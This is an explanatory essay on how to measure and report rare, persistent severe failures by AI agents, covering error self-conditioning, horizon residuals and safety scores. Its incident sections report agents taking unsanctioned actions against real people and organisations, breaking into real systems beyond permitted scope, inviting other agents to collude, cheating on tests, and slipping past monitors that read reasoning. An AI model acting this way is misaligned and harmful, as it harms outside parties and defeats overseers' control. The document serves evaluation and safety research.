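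When people or language models read a run from beginning to end, the earlier steps can affect how they label the later ones. This can't happen in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tasks, where a formula calculates the penalties. Rahman and colleagues told annotators to judge each step only on what the agent knew at the time. But on the science tasks, the annotation screen showed the entire run, the correct final answer and a language model's suggestions. Annotators were supposed to verify each step independently of the suggestions, which is hard to do with the answer in view. The stickiness ratios don't include the science runs, but earlier steps could still influence anyone who labels a run in order.

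The same concern applies to another of Rahman and colleagues' findings. They had a language model read each full run and classify every mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share classified as consequences rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last. This fits the idea that errors cause further errors, and a second model agreed fairly well with the classifications (Cohen's kappa of 0.64). But later mistakes also have more earlier ones they could be attributed to, which could raise the share by itself. And identifying a plausible cause by reading a run doesn't test whether it was the actual cause.

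Blind grading prevents graders' knowledge of earlier failures from affecting the marks they give later turns. A program splits the runs into single turns and shows graders turns from many runs in random order. The graders don't see the turns before and after, the marks other turns received, or whether the run succeeded.

The drawback is that many severe actions look harmless out of context. A command to delete a directory may be routine or catastrophic, depending on whether a backup exists. Rahman and colleagues found that a keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in their audit, and concluded that only a full reading catches them. A grader reading only one turn would do better than a keyword search, but would still have to guess whether a backup exists.

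A compromise is to give graders a short, neutral description of the situation, such as the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and which files have backups, without saying how it arose. An evaluator can also measure the bias by showing one group of graders a turn after the real severe turn, and another group the same turn after a harmless substitute. If the first group gives harsher marks, the difference comes from the graders.

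### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether past errors cause new ones. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy on single turns was falling as the task went on.

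To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. This design avoids the problems above. The researchers controlled the number of errors in each history, so differences between runs can't explain the result. A program checked the arithmetic, so grading couldn't become stricter. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

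With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a long history alone reduces accuracy. Larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, which for a text full of errors means making another error.

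Qwen3 thinking models, which reason before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. The models also start each turn without their earlier reasoning, and when the researchers read the new reasoning, they found no references to old answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, but telling the models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

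All of these models are far behind the current best. Leading agents now generally reason before they act, so the result for thinking models is probably the better guide. But that result comes from adding numbers, where the model can safely ignore all its old answers except the latest total, whereas an agent halfway through a software project has to use what it did earlier. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent tests, ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop.

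The experiment also varies the share of errors across a whole history, whereas agent B's history contains one severe turn out of 81 when it reaches turn 82. Sinha and colleagues' results don't establish that one failure is enough to set off another, or that wrong sums have the same effect as destructive actions. Peng and colleagues cite a study closer to misconduct, in which models played repeated games that reward both cooperation and betrayal. Replacing the visible history with invented records of cooperation of the same length made the models much more cooperative again.

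Wang and colleagues accept the planted-error experiment and the Toolathlon comparison as support for causal claims. They treat most other findings as observational, because errors don't occur at random across runs and are more common on hard tasks. They rate the overall evidence that errors make later errors more likely as "moderate".

### The horizon residual

Agents fail at long tasks more often than short ones even if nothing carries over from one part to the next. Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If the repairs are independent, the agent will complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the number of repairs alone doesn't explain the low rate.

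Their *horizon residual* measures this gap. The evaluator divides a long task into stages that can be checked, and starts the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete. If qᵢ is the chance of passing stage i from its checkpoint, the prediction for the full task is

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The evaluator then runs the whole task without interruption and calculates

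Horizon residual = log(P(expected) / P(observed))

Using the natural logarithm, the residual for the four repairs is log(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A residual of 0 means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it learned something useful along the way.

The residual is also a sum over the stages. If rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in an uninterrupted run that has passed every earlier stage, each stage contributes log(qᵢ/rᵢ). In Peng and colleagues' example, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third contributes most because its success rate fell from 80% to 44%.

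These numbers show where performance falls short of the prediction, but not why. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, the long transcript may have distracted the model, or the agent may have lost track of its goal. The trouble may also have started well before the third repair. The checkpoints could also have raised the prediction if they told the agent what the next stage was, which it wouldn't know in a full run. To identify a cause, the evaluator has to change one thing, for example by clearing the agent's history at intervals, and then calculate both the expected and observed rates again.

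Estimating the residual also takes a lot of data when success is rare. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the full task, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval for the residual would run from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent could be doing 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted. They warn that the formula understates the uncertainty when the estimates share tasks.

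A more basic limitation for persistence is that the residual leaves out everything after a run's first failed stage, because each rᵢ includes only runs that have passed all the earlier stages. The residual can detect hidden damage that passes the checks and causes trouble later, but it can't show whether agent B would recover at turn 82, because B's run has already failed by then.

### One error that lasts, or one error after another

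In Wang and colleagues' simple model of what happens after an error, a run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still fix, or irreversibly failed. The table gives the chance of moving between these conditions on each turn.

| Now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

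Here q is the chance of a new error, r the chance of recovery, and b the chance that an existing error becomes irreversible. Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5% as an illustration. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 turns. With a 25% chance of recovery on each contaminated turn, about 60% do. Contamination then lasts 3.3 turns on average instead of 20, and only one error in six becomes irreversible. Halving q without adding recovery would raise the share of surviving runs from 10% to about 31%.

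The percentages depend on the invented inputs, but the model shows that clustering doesn't require a series of new mistakes. With a recovery chance of 25%, a turn is contaminated 70% of the time after a contaminated turn and 3% of the time after a clean one, a ratio of 23. All the contaminated turns in a stretch come from one uncorrected error. Once the agent recovers, it is no more likely to make a new error than before. Under self-conditioning, by contrast, past errors raise the chance of new ones.

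To find out which is happening, an evaluator could compare the rate of new errors before an agent's first error with the rate after it has fully recovered. Wang and colleagues cite figures that come close to this comparison for an old coding agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent hasn't yet fixed the failed edit, and the failure is also a sign that the edit was difficult.

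Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents suggests that errors often last. In 74 of the runs, the agents kept and reused something false, such as a wrong belief about what a web page had shown. Agents or their supporting software responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief, and the same problem came back in a different form. A list of failure episodes would show this as several failures, although they had one cause.

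In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated error also contributed to the failure. Two errors in the same run are therefore not enough to show that one caused the other. A language model, Claude, made all of these judgments, and the researchers haven't yet measured how well people agree with it. The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents overcame.

### Testing a severe failure directly

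None of these experiments planted a severe failure in a realistic run and watched what followed. Wang and colleagues recommend planting specific faults, assigning them at random and including clean runs for comparison. An evaluator could apply this to agent B by copying its run just after turn 81, in a sealed test environment, and continuing from there many times under four conditions:

| | Severe turn left in the history | Severe turn replaced by a harmless one |
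|---|---|---|
| **Damage left in place** | The run as it happened | Effect of the damage alone |
| **Damage repaired** | Effect of the history alone | Neither |

If the severe turns stop whenever the evaluator repairs the damage, the environment was keeping the failure going. If they stop whenever the evaluator edits the history, the agent's record of its own behaviour was keeping it going. If they continue under all four conditions, the cause is probably the task, an outside event, or something earlier in the run. Graders should score the continuations without knowing the condition, since knowing it might lead them to expect a particular result.

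A large effect would be easy to detect. If half of the continuations had another severe turn under one condition and 5% did under another, about 15 continuations per condition would usually be enough to show the difference. Distinguishing 10% from 5% would take more than 400 per condition. All of the continuations would start from the same incident, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test on other severe failures before drawing general conclusions about the agent.

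Editing a run can also create contradictions. If the history shows the agent deleting a file that is still there, the agent may behave oddly because of the mismatch. Sinha and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked models to write out their reasoning, which no longer matched the planted answers. They generated matching reasoning by program and still found self-conditioning. For a severe failure, the evaluator could add a believable explanation, such as a message that an administrator has restored the file, and give the same message in a control run where nothing went wrong.

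## What should a report of rare severe failures contain?

Published reports of severe failures usually give the number of affected runs, and some also describe what happened in the worst run. But readers can't easily compare these counts because the total number of runs varies so much between reports, and the counts rarely show whether a failure lasted.

### A safety score for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, the newest from May 2026, on general research tasks and on simulated airline customer service. For the safety score, a language model checks the record of each run for broken rules. In the airline test, an agent must not change a booking without authorisation, charge or refund the wrong amount, skip the identity check, or let a customer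 talk it out of following the policy.

*Compliance* is the share of runs without a violation. *Harm severity* covers only the runs that have one. Each of those runs gets a weight for its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means less harm. The two measures combine into

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

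The product on the right is the chance of a violation times its average severity. It equals the average weight over all runs, with clean runs counted as 0, so it mixes frequency with severity as the mean loss does. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs and an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of its runs both have a safety score of 0.99. The first agent has a harm severity score of 0, and the second has a score of 0.75.

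Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. If safety had a quarter of the weight, an agent that caused catastrophic harm in 1% of its runs would lose only a quarter of a percentage point from its overall score. Instead, they treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

The safety score does not measure timing. If agent B's severe turns count as high-severity violations, its score is 0.9, because one run in ten is affected. It would still be 0.9 if that run had only one severe turn, or if its 20 severe turns were scattered. Agent A's score is 0, because all ten of its runs are affected. Rabanser and colleagues also plot the average number of violations per run, which would distinguish one severe turn from 20, but not 20 consecutive severe turns from 20 scattered ones.

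Another of their measures does use the order of actions. It counts how many actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one attempt at a task into another attempt at the same task. They suggest that consistency measures would catch systems that become unstable in long sessions, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023. But an agent that collapsed in the same way at the same turn of every run would be perfectly consistent. They list how errors build up over a long session as an open research question.

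Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. But according to Princeton's *Key Findings*, its summary of results, infrequent severe violations can be enough to block deployment. The airline test, in which each agent attempted 26 tasks five times, is also too small to rule out severe violations. By the zero-event formula, a model with none in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.3%. If only the 26 tasks are independent, the bound is 11%.

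### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The totals in the table come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), except the nine affected runs for Claude Mythos 5, which is the total of ten minus the one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

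| | Runs | Affected runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Ten of the 122 runs (8%) went out of bounds, but no model had a rate near 8%. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.9%, with an interval of 0.1% to 15%. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs that all stay in bounds are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

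These intervals assume that the runs were independent, and some weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Agents broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the fault doesn't fully explain their behavior. Nine affected runs with shared causes provide less information than nine unrelated ones, so the intervals are too narrow. Separate rates for the faulty and correct prompts would help readers judge how much the fault mattered.

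Mythos 5 had 17 actions in nine affected runs, or about 1.9 per run. AISI reports that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours", and that most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. A reader with only the counts might instead conclude that Mythos 5 slipped occasionally and recovered, like Agent A, which has two severe turns per affected run.

The technical report includes a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious run, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The timeline shows that the agent kept going after a member of the public had warned others about what it was doing, which is much better evidence of persistence than the number of actions. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, so we don't know how long the behaviour would have lasted in any run that was still going.

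An action on AISI's list can also involve many turns, so it is closer to a failure episode than to a severe turn. The published summary doesn't give the total number of turns, so a reader can use it to calculate the share of affected runs but not the tail fraction.

### One set of incidents, several rates

Anthropic published an assessment of similar incidents in 2026. In seven runs, its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found six of these runs in a first search of its records and the seventh later, then confirmed all seven in a much wider search.

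| Records included | Affected runs | Total records | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests where the model might have had internet access | 6 | about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Records that a first scan of the wider search flagged for review | 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The whole wider search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is almost 3,000 times the lowest, although the number of affected runs rose only from six to seven. The wider search covered training records, the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. In most of these records, the agent probably had no comparable opportunity to attack a real system. The rate of 1 in 69 million helps show how thoroughly Anthropic looked, but the rate of 1 in 23,500 is a better guide to what might happen in another test of the same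 kind.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of such a test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates apply only once an agent is in that situation, so an evaluator would have to multiply them by how often the situation arises to estimate the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic is cautious about the rates because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

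The count of failures also depends on the unit. Anthropic counts four incidents in the seven runs, because four of the runs repeated the same test and attacked the same target. A report should give both numbers, because the number of runs shows how often the agent went wrong and the number of incidents shows in how many different situations it did so.

One of the models stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. In a table of episodes, that would count as a recovery. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most of the new attempts. Anthropic concludes the recorded recovery may have been lucky.

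### What the report should include

A full report has nine parts, each of which answers a question that the others leave open.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Definition of a severe turn and the threshold, fixed before the runs | What did the evaluator count? |
| Exceedance curve | Would another threshold change the result? |
| Severe turns, failure episodes and affected runs, each with its total | How common are the failures, and how widely do they spread? |
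| Turn of onset | When does the trouble start, and could a shorter test miss it? |
| Length of each episode and how it ended | Did the agent recover without help? |
| Transition probabilities within runs | How likely is another severe turn after the last one? |
| Intervals from resampling whole runs | How much might the figures change in a new test? |
| Irreversible harm | What damage remains after the agent recovers? |
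| Turn-by-turn plot of every affected run | Is there a pattern that the summary figures miss? |

The definition should include who or what scored the turns, because scoring errors can look like severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues considered using the 50 original airline tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those 24, safety scores rose for almost every agent. A scorer can also miss real failures. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

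CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had people validate each case of successful cheating that it reported from its agent logs. Human review of flagged cases removes false alarms, but to estimate how many severe turns the scorer missed, people also have to read a random sample of the turns it did not flag.

The evaluator should report severe turns out of all turns and affected runs out of all runs. An episode can start only on the first turn of a run or right after an ordinary turn, so episodes should be reported out of those turns. Agent A had 980 such turns and started 20 episodes, while agent B had 981 and started one. If a failure requires a particular opportunity, such as internet access, the evaluator should also report how many runs provided it.

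The report should state whether each episode ended in recovery, an intervention or the end of the run. It should define recovery in advance, for example as ten ordinary turns in a row. If the agent notices the problem and abandons its task, as one of Anthropic's models did, that outcome needs its own label, because the run ends before ten more turns can be observed.

To calculate the intervals for ten runs, a program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each run's turns together in their original order, calculates all the figures for the new set, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval for each figure is the middle 95% of its results. AISI calculates the uncertainty of its cybersecurity measurements in a similar way, with 1,000 resamples of tasks and runs.

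Resampling works for almost any statistic, including those that depend on the order of turns, but it can't produce outcomes that didn't occur in the test. Agent A's tail fraction is 2% in every resample, so the interval has no width. Agent B's chance of a severe turn after a severe one is 100% in every resample that includes its bad run. The report should therefore give an exact interval for the share of affected runs alongside the resampled intervals. If some runs influenced others, as in AISI's test, the evaluator should resample each linked group as a unit.

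### The report for agents A, B and C

Suppose also that the invented agent A's severe turns are turns 30 and 70 in every run, and that every severe turn by A or B deletes a file that has no backup.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exceedance curve above loss 0 | 2% up to loss 100 | 2% up to loss 100 | 50% up to loss 40, then 0% |
| Severe turns, out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
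| Affected runs, out of 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure episodes, out of possible starts | 20 of 980 | 1 of 981 | 0 of 1,000 |
| First severe turn in each affected run | Turn 30 | Turn 81 | None |
| Lasting rise in mean loss | None | Turn 81, in one run | Turn 51, in all ten runs |
| Episode lengths | Twenty of 1 turn | One of 20+ turns | None |
| How the episodes ended | 20 recoveries | End of run | None |
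| Severe turns after a severe turn | 0 of 20 | 19 of 19 | No cases |
| Severe turns after an ordinary turn | 20 of 970 | 1 of 971 | 0 of 990 |
| 95% interval for the tail fraction, from resampling runs | 2% to 2% | 0% to 6% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact 95% interval for the share of affected runs | 69% to 100% | 0.3% to 45% | 0% to 26% |
| Severe turns with irreversible harm | 20 | 20 | 0 |

(C's exact interval is the one-sided zero-event bound.)

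The exceedance curve distinguishes agent C from A and B, but A and B have the same values until the row for affected runs. That row doesn't establish persistence. The number of episodes is the first row that depends on the order of the turns.

The plot below makes the difference easy to see. Each line is one run, and each character is one turn, with a dot for a loss of 0, an "o" for 40 and an "X" for 100. Spaces separate blocks of ten turns.

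```
A  .......... .......... .........X .......... .......... .......... .........X .......... .......... ..........
B  .......... .......... .......... .......... .......... .......... .......... .......... XXXXXXXXXX XXXXXXXXXX
C  .......... .......... .......... .......... .......... oooooooooo oooooooooo oooooooooo oooooooooo oooooooooo
```

A report that plotted only affected runs would leave out C's line, because none of C's runs is affected, so the evaluator should also plot the unaffected runs with the highest mean loss. For real runs, which may last hundreds of turns, readers also need to know what happened at each point. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

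### Too many figures

A developer can easily choose a flattering row from a table of 14. Agent A's developer could truthfully report that the agent recovered from every failure within one turn. Agent B's developer could truthfully report that 90% of runs had no severe failures, and agent C's that there were none.

Chance can also mislead someone who compares two versions of an agent on many measures. If the versions are equally good and there are 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to show a difference. The measures in the table overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics and warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

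The evaluator should name one main figure before the runs, state which result would count as unacceptable, and publish the whole table whatever it shows. Dropping most of the measures would make selective reporting easier, because readers couldn't see what the developer had left out. The other measures help explain the main figure, and a surprising result in one of them is a reason for another test.

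### Too few events

If a test contains only one affected run, most of the statistics in the table describe little besides that run. The table therefore gives the transition figures as counts, because B's stickiness ratio of 971 would look far more precise than it is.

With so few events, the plot and the list of episodes are more useful than any ratio, because they record what happened without estimating a rate. They show that B once failed for at least 20 turns in a row, which is worth knowing even if nobody can say how often it would happen again. Similarly, AISI observed a few events under very specific conditions in its own incident and can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but it considers the behaviour serious because it was possible and sustained.

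Researchers can restart the agent from a point inside an affected run, as Anthropic did, to gather more evidence about that incident without waiting for another rare failure.

### Confidential logs

Transcripts can contain customers' data, passwords, unreleased products or working instructions for an attack. A developer may have good reasons not to publish them.

Most of the report doesn't require the text of the transcripts, though. With a file of run numbers, turn numbers, losses and any interventions, readers could draw the plots, try a different threshold and recalculate every row of the table except the one for irreversible harm, which needs one more column. The timing of failures might sometimes be sensitive too, but it reveals far less than the transcripts.

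Readers can't use such a file to check whether the losses are right. Someone independent has to see the transcripts to do that. Anthropic has given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts of its incidents and to others from outside the period when they occurred. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript. CAISI instead published excerpts that illustrate the cheating it found. Excerpts show that a failure was real, but readers can't judge how long it lasted unless the excerpts include the turns before and after it.

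### When a simple count is enough

When a single occurrence is unacceptable, as with a leak of patient records, the main figure should be the share of affected runs. By that figure B is safer than A, even though only B's failure persisted.

Aviation regulators take this approach to the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The target limits the number of catastrophic failures per hour flown, regardless of how long each failure lasts.

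Readers can also use the share of affected runs to calculate the risk over a whole deployment. If runs are independent and 10% of them are affected, as in B's test, the chance of at least one affected run reaches 90% after 22 runs. A rate of 0.1% still gives a 63% chance of at least one severe failure in 1,000 runs. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 19,500, and an evaluator would need about 58,000 runs without a severe failure to establish that with 95% confidence. Few evaluators can do that many, so a company that can't accept a single failure needs a safeguard that blocks the action before it happens, whatever the test results.

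Persistence is then a secondary matter, but it still affects how much damage follows if the safeguard fails.
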